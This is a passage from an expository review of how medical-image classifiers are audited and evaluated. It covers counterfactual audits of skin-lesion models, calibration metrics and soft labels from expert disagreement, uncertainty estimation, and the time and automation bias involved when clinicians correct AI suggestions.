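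The researchers discarded images that had visible defects or didn't change the classifier's answer. For each remaining pair, the dermatologists said which image looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences and judged whether they made medical sense. The classifier's change of answer is evidence that the explanations are faithful, since the researchers ran the classifier on both versions.

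The dermatologists usually agreed with most of the classifiers about which image looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm. On dermatoscope images, which it had never been trained on, its kappa with the dermatologists was negative, and it tended to treat darker pigment as a sign of a harmless lesion. The smartphone app Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts was a poor guide to accuracy.

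DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding directly. The counterfactuals suggested that making an image pinker shifted one classifier, DeepDerm, towards a prediction of "benign" and another, Scanoma, towards "malignant". The researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real photographs, which doesn't require a generator, and both classifiers' scores moved as predicted. They couldn't run the same check on most other features, because no reliable tool can add an irregular pigment network, for example, without changing anything else. The main conclusions are unchanged in the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

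These audits depend heavily on the generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change in the picture may reflect what the generator has learned about how images look rather than the classifier's decision, and proposes a method without a generator. Rahman and colleagues measured such side effects. When they increased pigmentation, a separate feature detector measured a rise of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation but 7.2 in the blue-whitish veil. About 80 per cent of the images from an early version of their generator had colours outside the normal range for real photographs. They reduced this to between 7 and 13 per cent before the audit, which mattered because colour alone affected the classifiers.

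Realistic generated images make it easier for experts to judge the changes, but they do not guarantee that an explanation is sound, because a generator can produce realistic signs of disease that are unrelated to the classifier's decision. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of generated retinal images, experts could not tell the colour photographs from real ones, though they identified generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance.

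The dermatologists' descriptions also have limits. They can report only differences that they notice and have words for, so they may not mention subtle texture that affects a classifier. How often they mention a feature doesn't measure its importance, because it depends on how common the feature is and how readily the generator changes it. Some possible causes also can't be separated. For example, several classifiers gave higher scores when the surrounding skin was darker, but the images didn't show whether skin tone or lighting was responsible.

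### Should validation replace explanation?

According to Chanda and colleagues, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues have argued that thorough testing on internal and external data can settle doubts about a model's reliability without the problems that explanations bring. The case is strong, because patients need correct diagnoses, and a biopsy can check a diagnosis much more directly than any test can check a heat map. In the reader study, adding explanations also raised clinicians' trust by 17.5 per cent but hardly changed their accuracy.

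Chanda and colleagues reply that validation is important but doesn't help a clinician decide whether to accept a particular suggestion. This is a good argument for faithful explanations. An unfaithful explanation would be worse for the clinician than none, since it gives a false reason to accept a mistake.

A better reply is that audits can find failures that validation misses, because validation reveals only the failures that the test images bring out. A shortcut such as relying on surgical ink will go unnoticed if the clinics in the validation study have the same habits. An audit can suggest which conditions to vary, and DeGrave and colleagues propose using theirs to find faults before paying for trials at several hospitals. Their finding about pink images, for example, gives developers a reason to test a classifier with different cameras and lighting. Determining the size of the problem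 still requires measuring performance, as it did for ink.

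## Is the model unsure where the experts are unsure?

A clinician deciding whether to accept a model's suggestion needs to know the model's confidence in it as well as the reasons for it. Researchers compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, and its probabilities with the spread of experts' answers. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. Much of the evidence comes from lay people labelling small photographs or digits. The medical evidence covers skin conditions, blood tests and scans, but one of the main skin experiments used simulated dermatologists.

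### Confidence and correctness

A model is calibrated if it is right in 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 80 per cent, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it departs from this. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by the model's confidence in its chosen label, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

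ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the model in the running example labels 160 of the 200 lesions correctly, and its confidences fall into three bins.

| Average confidence | Lesions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 25 | 0.625 | 0.025 |

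ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

Averaging within a bin can hide large errors. Suppose a bin holds 50 lesions. The model gives 25 of them a confidence of 0.72 and gets 22 right, and gives the other 25 a confidence of 0.88 and gets 18 right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the gap is zero. Yet confidence is off by 16 percentage points in each half, and the model is right less often where it is more confident.

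Narrower bins would expose this but would each hold fewer cases. In a bin of 13 lesions where a perfectly calibrated model has 80 per cent confidence, its accuracy would typically differ from its confidence by about 9 points by chance. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. For one network, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.97 per cent with bins of equal width and 5.71 per cent with bins that held equal numbers of predictions.

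Even a perfect ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that answers "mole, 70 per cent" for every lesion has an ECE of zero, because 140 of the 200 lesions are moles. The Brier score penalises this. It needs no bins, and it averages the squared errors of all the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

The Brier score compares p_ik, the probability the model gives class k on image i, with y_ik, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A model that always answers "mole, 70 per cent" scores 0.42, while one that gives the correct label 90 per cent every time scores 0.02. Because the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell the classes apart, a poor score doesn't show which of the two is weak.

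### Ten experts split six to four

Both scores need a correct answer for each image. If that answer is a majority vote, it doesn't record how close the vote was. A soft label does. When six of ten dermatologists say "melanoma" and four say "mole", the soft label is 0.6 and 0.4. Researchers can compare the experts' shares p with the model's probabilities q by their cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ_k p_k log q_k

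Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the experts' shares, but it doesn't reach zero if the experts disagree. The remainder is the entropy of the experts' answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Subtracting it gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an exact match. Another option is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

h(p, q) = √(½ Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)²)

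Suppose the experts split six to four on every image and a study counts the majority answer as correct. For every image, model A assigns the majority answer a probability of 100 per cent, and model B assigns it 60 per cent.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority label | 0 | 0.4 |
| ECE against a randomly chosen expert | 0.4 | 0 |
| Squared error against the experts' shares | 0.32 | 0 |
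| Hellinger distance from the experts' shares | 0.47 | 0 |

Model B matches the majority every time but with only 60 per cent confidence, so it scores as badly underconfident on the usual test. Model A passes that test, even though four in ten experts would reject its answer. Model A's cross-entropy is infinite because it assigns zero probability to an answer that some experts chose.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes this as a hidden bias in medical testing that favours models matching the single label over models with realistic uncertainty. Accuracy also does little to distinguish an expert from a guesser on these images. An eleventh expert from the same pool would match the majority on 60 per cent of them, while a coin toss would match it on 50 per cent. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when reference labels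 are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

The conflict comes from using the majority vote as the label. If the labels came from biopsies instead, and 60 per cent of these lesions turned out to be what the majority had said, the labels would vary and model B would be calibrated against them too.

### Why majority votes make a model overconfident

Large neural networks are often overconfident, and the standard repair is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by a constant T:

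q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher T brings the probabilities closer together but never changes which label has the highest probability. If the raw score for melanoma is 2 higher than the score for mole, the model's confidence in melanoma is 88 per cent when T is 1, 73 per cent when T is 2 and 60 per cent when T is about 4.9. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled images kept out of training.

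Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, majority votes make this T too low. Suppose the experts split six to four in favour of melanoma on a lesion, and the model already gives melanoma 88 per cent. With the majority label, any further increase in confidence lowers the cross-entropy, so the lesion pulls T down. With a soft label, cross-entropy is lowest at 60 per cent, so the lesion pulls T up. Images that the model gets wrong also pull T up, which usually stops it from falling very far, but with majority labels, ambiguous images like this one still pull it down when they should pull it up.

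The proof assumes that the model's confidence in the majority answer is higher than the share of experts who chose it. If the model is also about as confident on disputed images as on clear ones, its error grows as the experts disagree more. Tao and colleagues found this pattern in all three combinations of data and network they checked.

In an artificial dataset where one group of points had labels split 70 to 30, temperature scaling on majority votes cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those votes from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent. But against labels drawn at random from the true split, ECE rose from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent. A developer who measured ECE only against majority votes would have thought that the scaling had worked.

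### Fitting to the experts' answers instead

Tao and colleagues also tested several remedies that leave the trained network unchanged. One test used CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs in ten everyday categories; about 51 lay people labelled each photograph. Another used ISIC 2019, the public collection of skin images. The table gives ECE in per cent, measured against answers drawn at random from each image's annotators.

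| Adjustment, and the labels used to fit it | CIFAR-10H (ResNet-50) | Skin lesions (EfficientNet-B4) | Skin lesions (ViT-S/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 25.87 | 21.28 |
| Temperature, majority votes | 4.29 | 18.72 | 17.04 |
| Temperature, all answers | 1.51 | 9.76 | 7.10 |
| Temperature, one random answer per image | 1.45 | 10.09 | 7.47 |
| Temperature, votes softened by the model's own doubt | 1.57 | 9.34 | 15.49 |
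| Dirichlet method, all answers | 1.25 | 8.35 | 6.32 |
| Step function, all answers | 0.72 | 1.77 | 2.05 |

On CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority votes and 3.18 with all the answers, so temperature scaling on votes reduced overconfidence, but not by enough.

Using one random expert answer per image worked about as well as using all of them, with a difference of at most 0.6 percentage points in any of the eight combinations of data and network. One answer can be enough because temperature scaling fits only one number. If experts split six to four on each of 1,000 lesions, and one expert is picked at random to label each lesion, about 600 of the labels will match the majority. The best confidence is then about 60 per cent, the same as with all the answers. Developers who can afford only one label per image can therefore still get a good temperature, provided they assign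 the experts at random. If the same dermatologist labels everything, the labels will reflect that person's threshold instead of how much experts disagree.

A single answer can't show which images divide experts, though. Kohli's language models needed many answers per item to learn that.

The remedy based on the model's uncertainty needs only majority-vote labels. It computes the average probability that the model assigns to classes other than the majority label, then spreads that amount evenly over all the classes. This worked well on CIFAR-10H but barely helped one of the skin networks, whose uncertainty was a poor predictor of how much the annotators disagreed.

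The Dirichlet method, which can adjust every class separately, gave the best overall results when fitted to all the answers. When fitted to majority votes, it had an ECE of 4.46 per cent on CIFAR-10H, slightly worse than temperature scaling on the same votes, so its extra flexibility did not make up for the wrong target. The step function corrects only the confidence in the top label, which is all that ECE measures. It had the lowest ECE on these three networks, but on the first skin network its Brier score was worse than the Dirichlet method's (0.539 against 0.518).

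The skin results need more caution because no dermatologists took part. Tao and colleagues simulated nine annotators per image from a table of how often dermatologists might confuse each pair of conditions. On average, a simulated annotator agreed with the reference label 75 per cent of the time. The chance of confusion depended only on the lesion's class, so an obvious melanoma got as much simulated disagreement as a borderline one. The experiment can therefore show that a model's overall level of confidence was wrong, but not whether the model is unsure about the lesions that dermatologists would be unsure about.

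### How well do networks match lay people's uncertainty?

CIFAR-10H is better suited to that question, since its disagreements come from real people looking at particular images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-entropy of 0.55 between independent groups of observers and uses it as the human ceiling. Lower is better, and a network can beat this ceiling. The best network of Tao and colleagues reached 0.255 on half of the images after adjustment. Each group's answers contain noise, and cross-entropy heavily penalises a group if nobody in it chose an answer that someone in the other group did. A network avoids this penalty by giving every answer at least a small probability.

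Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks with different weightings of two tasks, labelling images and learning what images look like in general. The network with 80 per cent of the weight on the second task matched people's answers most closely, although none of the networks was trained on soft labels.

Training on soft labels, which keep all of people's answers for each image, is more direct. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H images ranging from agreement to strong disagreement. They trained small classifiers on top of a fixed network, some on majority votes and others on soft labels. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from people's answers from 0.596 to 0.406 and left accuracy at about 78 per cent. The correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and that of people's answers rose from 0.35 to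 0.49, which still leaves most of the variation in people's disagreement unexplained.

Soft labels can also help because asking several people about each image corrects some wrong labels, which would improve a model even if researchers kept only the majority answer. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 lay people judge images of digits, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Each image got about six sets of answers. Some images were real handwriting, and others were artificial blends of two digits, labelled by a neural network.

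People's majority answer differed from the original label for about 3 per cent of the handwritten digits and 33 per cent of the artificial ones. The researchers then trained networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels. The table uses KL divergence to show how far one network's probabilities were from people's answers on new images that people had disagreed about.

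| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Artificial digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| New majority | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Correcting the labels helped, and keeping the spread of people's answers helped more. On the handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the network's confidence and the share of people who had been unsure about an image was −0.70 with soft labels, which keep that spread, and −0.47 with majority labels during the last stage of training. On the artificial digits, labels made by a network were a poor substitute for people's labels. On disputed images, a network trained on them matched 88 per cent of these labels but only 56 per cent of people's majority answers.

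All of these networks were small. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for medical images, where disagreement has other causes.

### Images that people can't recognise

Sometimes the best answer is that the image isn't good enough. A dermatologist can ask for another photograph, but most classifiers have to spread their probability over the available diagnoses. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ten familiar mammals, such as tigers and zebras, and an eleventh option for images that showed none of them or were unrecognisable. The test included 200 photographs that the researchers had cropped, blurred, darkened or otherwise damaged to varying degrees. For each one, 134 lay people chose among the 11 options, enough to estimate the share of people who would choose each option to within about 5 percentage points.

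The researchers combined five networks with eight methods of estimating when to abstain. On the damaged photographs, the combinations' average Hellinger distance from people's answers ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. Model A in the six-to-four example had a distance of 0.47 despite giving no probability to the answer chosen by 40 per cent, so even the best combination was further from people's answers than model A was.

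No method did well on both clear and unrecognisable images. One combination had a distance of only 0.08 on ordinary photographs of the ten mammals but 0.997, almost the maximum, on pictures of other things, because it hardly ever abstained. The networks were trained only on clear photographs of the ten mammals and date from 2023, so the exact distances are weak evidence about current models.

A medical version would need far more expert time. Lee, Kim and colleagues calculate that the same precision for 14 chest X-ray findings would take at least 107 radiologists per image.

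### Skin conditions without a settled diagnosis

Dermatologists often list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, which is more informative than a vote for one. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) used these lists to test classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions. The test set contained 1,949 cases, according to *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024).

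The usual way to combine the lists is to give each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Suppose one dermatologist writes "melanoma, then mole", another writes only "mole", and a third writes "melanoma, then haemangioma". Melanoma gets 2 points, mole 1.5 and haemangioma 0.5. Dividing by the total of 4 gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Earlier studies then scored classifiers only against the top diagnosis.

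Stutz and colleagues treat these probabilities as estimates, because other dermatologists would have written different lists. They used a statistical model to generate 1,000 alternative sets of probabilities compatible with the lists, scored the classifiers against each set and averaged the results. In at least a quarter of cases, the top diagnosis was clearly uncertain. Accuracy over the whole test set varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which set they used, and differences between classifiers can easily be smaller than that.

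In one case, six dermatologists' lists gave haemangioma and melanoma similar support. One classifier's three most likely diagnoses included haemangioma but not melanoma, while another's included both. If the single reference label had been haemangioma, both classifiers would have scored the same. Under the new method, the second classifier's list contained the top diagnosis in nearly every draw. The first classifier's list did so in 70 per cent of draws under one statistical model and 52 per cent under another. Two weaknesses of the method are that its results vary with the statistical model and that they depend on how much the researchers trust each dermatologist's list, for which nobody knows the right value.

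Asking more dermatologists would remove only part of the uncertainty. If thousands of them listed their diagnoses, we might know that the profession favours haemangioma over melanoma by 55 to 45. The diagnosis would still be unsettled, and a good model should still give haemangioma a probability of about 55 per cent.

The same problem affects models that express uncertainty by listing several diagnoses. In conformal prediction, developers use labelled cases to decide how long the lists must be to contain the reference label in, say, 90 per cent of cases. If the labels are majority votes, model A in the six-to-four example can list only the majority diagnosis and be counted as correct, even though it omits what 40 per cent of experts think. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) instead uses dermatologists' ranked diagnoses to set the length. According to Tao and colleagues,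 lists whose length was set using majority votes fell short of their target coverage by up to 10 per cent on dermatology data.

### Ambiguous images and gaps in knowledge

A model can give a lesion a 50 per cent chance of being melanoma for two reasons. The photograph may not contain enough information to tell a melanoma from a mole, in which case experts would probably disagree as well. Or the model may have been trained on too few lesions of that kind, even though dermatologists would recognise this one. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and only the second shrinks with more training data.

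One way to separate them is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. If network i gives melanoma a probability of pᵢ, and p̄ is the average over the networks, then

total uncertainty = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term measures ambiguity and the second measures lack of knowledge. If four networks all output a probability of 0.5, the terms are 0.25 and 0, so all of the uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity in the image. If two output 0.95 and two output 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the terms are about 0.05 and 0.20, so the uncertainty comes mainly from differences in what the networks have learned.

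Khalin and colleagues used experts' votes to improve the estimate of ambiguity. They trained one group of networks on ordinary labels to estimate lack of knowledge, then trained a copy of that group further on soft labels made from the votes to estimate ambiguity. Once trained, the system needs no experts because the second group predicts how much they would disagree.

The researchers set aside the cases with the highest uncertainty, as a laboratory might do for manual checking, and measured accuracy on the rest. They calculated how far the results fell short of an ideal ordering that would set aside every error first. On images of blood tests labelled by six experts, the new method reduced this shortfall by 49 per cent compared with the same networks without expert votes. After the researchers set aside less than 40 per cent of the images, accuracy on the rest reached 100 per cent.

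The gains on other images varied. When networks outlined parts of the retina, the shortfall was about a third smaller than with the best method that used no expert votes, but for lung nodules it was only 7 per cent smaller. Using the experts' actual votes on the nodule scans would have reduced the shortfall much further, so the networks had learned to predict only part of the experts' disagreement.

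Some experts' doubts were also more informative than others'. On the blood tests, estimates based on the most accurate expert worked almost as well as those based on all six. Estimates based on the least accurate expert were worse than the confidence of a single ordinary network. Estimates based on the three best experts were better than those based on the full panel, which suggests that disagreement did not come only from ambiguous images.

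Experts can lack knowledge too. Cino and colleagues cite research in which doctors were more accurate on the skin tones they saw most often. A panel with little experience of dark skin may disagree about a lesion that other dermatologists would find easy, and a model trained on the panel's votes would learn to treat such lesions as inherently ambiguous.

Networks can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the study by Cino and colleagues, the number of images that every network misclassified was higher than chance would explain. If the networks also give such an image the same wrong label with high confidence, both terms of the formula will be small. The dermatologists agreed with one another less on these images (kappa 0.275) than on images that every network classified correctly (0.456), which is a sign of doubt. Predicted expert disagreement might therefore flag some errors that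 the networks' confidence misses.

### Should a model copy overconfident experts?

So far, this section has treated matching the experts' uncertainty as good, but the experts may be overconfident. Pavlovic and colleagues cite psychological research in which people showed little general overconfidence on questions with two possible answers but a lot when they had to give a numerical range. Because of this, Pavlovic and colleagues offered "unsure" as an answer instead of asking for percentages. The research was on people in general, and doctors who regularly learn how their cases turned out may be better calibrated.

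Doctors' stated confidence is hard to use because two dermatologists who are equally confident may rate themselves differently, one choosing 4 out of 5 and the other 3. Stutz and colleagues consider such ratings too inconsistent to compare between dermatologists, so they kept only the order of the diagnoses.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a collection in which three dermatologists recorded their diagnoses and confidence for patients' own photographs. Such a collection could also be used to test the confidence that image-and-text models state in words. Researchers would ask a model for a percentage with each diagnosis, calculate its ECE, and check whether it is confident on the same cases as the dermatologists. The results would depend heavily on the choice of cases. The comparison started with 318 cases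 that all three dermatologists considered good enough to judge, but only 78 were usable because of how the public files store the diagnoses. On those 78, the dermatologists were less confident and their diagnoses more varied than on the 240 left out, so a model that was rightly cautious on the 78 might look too cautious on ordinary cases.

A whole panel can be overconfident too. Suppose nine of ten dermatologists call each of 100 lesions a mole, but biopsies show that 30 are melanomas. A model that copies the panel gives melanoma a probability of 10 per cent. It matches the experts perfectly, but it estimates the risk at a third of the true rate. Its Brier score against the biopsies is 0.50, while a model that gave 30 per cent would score 0.42. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that making models more human-like can reproduce people's overconfidence along with their other errors.

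Where an independent test exists, developers should therefore calibrate the probability of disease against that test. The expected split among experts is still useful, but as a separate number, because an average of the two would misstate both. For example, a clinician who reads "melanoma 30 per cent, and nine in ten dermatologists would call this a mole" learns that the lesion may need a biopsy and that a second opinion is unlikely to reveal the danger.

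For some conditions, expert opinion is the only reference available, so developers can't show that a model is better calibrated than the panel. Even a biopsy doesn't fully solve the problem, because pathologists often disagree about skin tissue. If several pathologists have read the slides, developers can use their votes as soft labels, which would at least stop the model from treating a narrow majority as a certain diagnosis.

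## What does the time spent correcting a model show?

Correction time is the time an expert spends checking a model's output and fixing it until it is acceptable. Agreement scores such as kappa don't measure how much work a mismatch causes. If the model labels an ordinary pale mole a melanoma, a dermatologist can dismiss the answer in seconds. If the mole looks like a melanoma, the dermatologist may study it for a minute and then ask a colleague. Two models can therefore have the same kappa with a panel of experts but take very different amounts of time to correct. Nearly all the evidence comes from trained professionals, but much of it concerns whole readings or outlines of organs, and few studies time the correction of individual labels.

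### What researchers record

Three related measures are easier to collect: the number of edits, the overrule rate (the share of the model's outputs that the expert rejects) and the total reading time with and without the model. An eye tracker can add finer detail, such as the extra fixations dermatologists make when they disagree with AI advice. Some studies grade the edits instead of counting them. In *Varian ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, users rated the editing each outline needed as none, minor, moderate or major.

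The simplest way to log time is with a stopwatch that the expert pauses during interruptions. *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022) used a hidden software timer that paused after a minute without mouse or keyboard activity. Researchers can also use the gap between one saved answer and the next, but those gaps include breaks. *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) discarded 598 gaps that averaged nearly an hour, and the remaining gaps averaged two seconds.

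Results also depend on which period a study measures. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a study of three English hospital centres, found that AI assistance shortened the average turnaround at one of them by 30.1 hours. This is far longer than anyone spends looking at a biopsy because turnaround includes waiting, and pathologists who used the AI ordered fewer extra stains.

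### When does a model save time?

Suppose a dermatologist takes 60 seconds to diagnose a lesion unaided, 20 seconds to check and accept the model's answer, and 90 seconds to reject it and work out the right one. Correcting takes longer than starting afresh because the dermatologist has to consider the model's answer as well. If the dermatologist accepts a share a of the answers, the average time per lesion is

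20a + 90(1 − a)

This is less than 60 when a is greater than 30/70, so the model saves time only if the dermatologist accepts more than 43 per cent of its answers. In general, the break-even share is

(correcting − unaided) / (correcting − accepting)

If the dermatologist checks more carefully and takes 40 seconds to accept an answer, the break-even share rises to 30/50, or 60 per cent.

Holm and colleagues provide real figures for this calculation. They studied sleep staging, in which a technologist uses brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity to assign each 30-second stretch of a recording to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or deep sleep. Sixteen technologists staged the same hour of sleep, recorded both with standard laboratory equipment and with a device that patients put on themselves at home. In some sessions, half the stretches came with a suggested stage. All the suggestions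 came from a human technologist, but half were labeled as coming from an AI, and the researchers had made some wrong on purpose.

| Suggestion | Laboratory: seconds | Laboratory: accuracy (%) | Home device: seconds | Home device: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 81.5 |
| Correct | 1.9 | 90.8 | 2.1 | 88.0 |
| Wrong | 2.2 | 82.1 | 2.2 | 74.2 |

If we assume that people accepted every correct suggestion and corrected every wrong one, the break-even share for the laboratory recording is (2.2 − 2.0) / (2.2 − 1.9), or 67 per cent. About 68 per cent of the suggestions were correct, so they should have saved almost no time, and they saved none. For the home device, even accepting a correct suggestion took longer than working without one, so better suggestions would have improved accuracy but not speed. The times are rounded to a tenth of a second, so the break-even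 share is very approximate.

Holm and colleagues estimate that suggestions could save 17 minutes on a full night's recording, but this seems to come from comparing correct suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestions. The harm from wrong suggestions is also uncertain, because many of them were not planted but came from stretches where the technologist who supplied the suggestions disagreed with the majority. Those stretches were probably harder to stage even without a wrong suggestion.

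### Reviewing a night's sleep

Technologists can save more time when software scores the whole night first. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023), research assistants timed technologists at a Singapore hospital, excluding phone calls and other interruptions. Scoring a recording by hand took 70.7 minutes on average, and reviewing the software's scores took 32.1. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

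The technologists changed the sleep stage in 11.6 per cent of the 30-second stretches. After those changes, the scores' agreement with an independent expert elsewhere fell from 79.6 to 78.4 per cent. The review made almost no difference where that expert and the hospital's technologists had agreed when scoring by hand. Choo and colleagues conclude that most of the changed stretches probably had no clear answer. An edit may therefore reflect an expert's own threshold rather than an error by the model. Review did improve the scoring of breathing problems and brief awakenings, and the researchers expect that checking mainly those would take about 15 minutes.

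Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman asked 12 technicians at a Dutch sleep centre to score recordings by hand and, at least four months later, to correct a computer's scores for the same recordings. The median time fell from 32.6 to 24.5 minutes for sleep staging and from 44.5 to 18.5 minutes for marking leg movements. The technicians also agreed more with one another, with kappa rising from 0.76 to 0.80 for staging and from 0.72 to 0.91 for leg movements. The computer may have helped them avoid lapses, but because they all started from the same draft, their agreement would also have risen if they had left its mistakes uncorrected.

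### Fast because the model is right, or because nobody checked?

In the running example, suppose the model labels 160 of the 200 lesions correctly. A dermatologist who accepts those answers and corrects the other 40 needs 160 × 20 + 40 × 90 = 6,800 seconds, or 113 minutes. One who accepts all 200 answers needs only 67 minutes but gets 40 lesions wrong. The second reading is faster only because it leaves the errors in, so correction time means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

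Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured both reading time and accuracy. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The average time for two radiologists to read a case fell from 21 to 13 seconds. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67 to 86 per cent, but the share of cancers they caught fell from 81 to 75 per cent, or 23 fewer overall.

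With AI, the radiologists withdrew 168 of their earlier warnings and added only 6. Of the withdrawn warnings, 57 were for women who had cancer. Radiologists change some answers on any second reading, but chance alone is very unlikely to make the changes so one-sided. The AI's threshold had been set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and this seems to have led the radiologists to give fewer warnings.

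The effect can depend on experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans to check for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that may burst. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The last two columns give the percentage of false alarms that the radiologists rated as certainly not an aneurysm.

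| Radiologists | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Dismissed without AI (%) | Dismissed with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 228 | 164 | 63 | 23 |
| Moderately experienced | 157 | 126 | 60 | 47 |
| Very experienced | 154 | 118 | 63 | 63 |

All three groups became faster, by 19 to 28 per cent, but the AI's mistakes swayed mainly the less experienced radiologists. The inexperienced group recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false alarms it saw, compared with 9 without AI. It also found every aneurysm with AI, up from 69 per cent without it, so trusting the AI helped these radiologists as well as misleading them. Kim and colleagues did not specifically select scans with aneurysms that the AI had missed, though readers who trust the AI might finish those scans fastest.

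Studies need cases that the model is known to get wrong, because otherwise they can't show whether people accept its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

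Overrule rates are just as ambiguous as time, since a low rate can mean a good model or an expert who defers to it. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 instances where at least five of them contradicted the AI, but this count leaves out the AI's mistakes that they accepted. It helps to record the expert's own answer before showing the model's. The English prostate study did this for 386 patients, and pathologists changed 21 diagnoses or cancer grades after seeing the AI's output. Five of the changes might have affected treatment.

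### Reading times in radiology and pathology

*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* is one of the few studies to report both time and accuracy for a pure labelling task. Three spine surgeons sorted 50 X-rays into two levels of bone maturity. Without AI, they took 35 to 43 seconds per image. With AI, each surgeon took 10 to 12 seconds less. Their accuracy rose from 86 to 88 per cent, from 78 to 88 per cent and from 72 to 86 per cent, though only the last gain was statistically significant.

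In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the time per image fell from 40 to 23 seconds with AI assistance. *AI for pathologists* reports that checking a lymph-node slide for the spread of cancer took 54.7 seconds on average without AI and 42.1 with it. A chemical stain that highlights cancer cells cut the time further, to 26.2 seconds, but the stain costs money and takes time to prepare.

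AI doesn't always make readers faster. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds with AI, and a senior radiologist's rose from 89 to 103. Kim and colleagues found that readers were faster with AI on the same task, but they told their radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself, which may have encouraged them to search less.

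These are all total reading times. They don't separate cases where the expert accepted the model's answer from cases where they corrected it, so we can't use them to calculate a break-even share. Evidence on correction itself is limited for classification.

### Sorting wildlife photographs

Ecologists often count the images that people no longer need to review. Automatic cameras take millions of photographs of animals, but also many of empty grass. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes a project in Idaho where a detector removed about 80 per cent of images from manual review, by the project owner's estimate. Many of the images were empty, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model and the experts agree on species.

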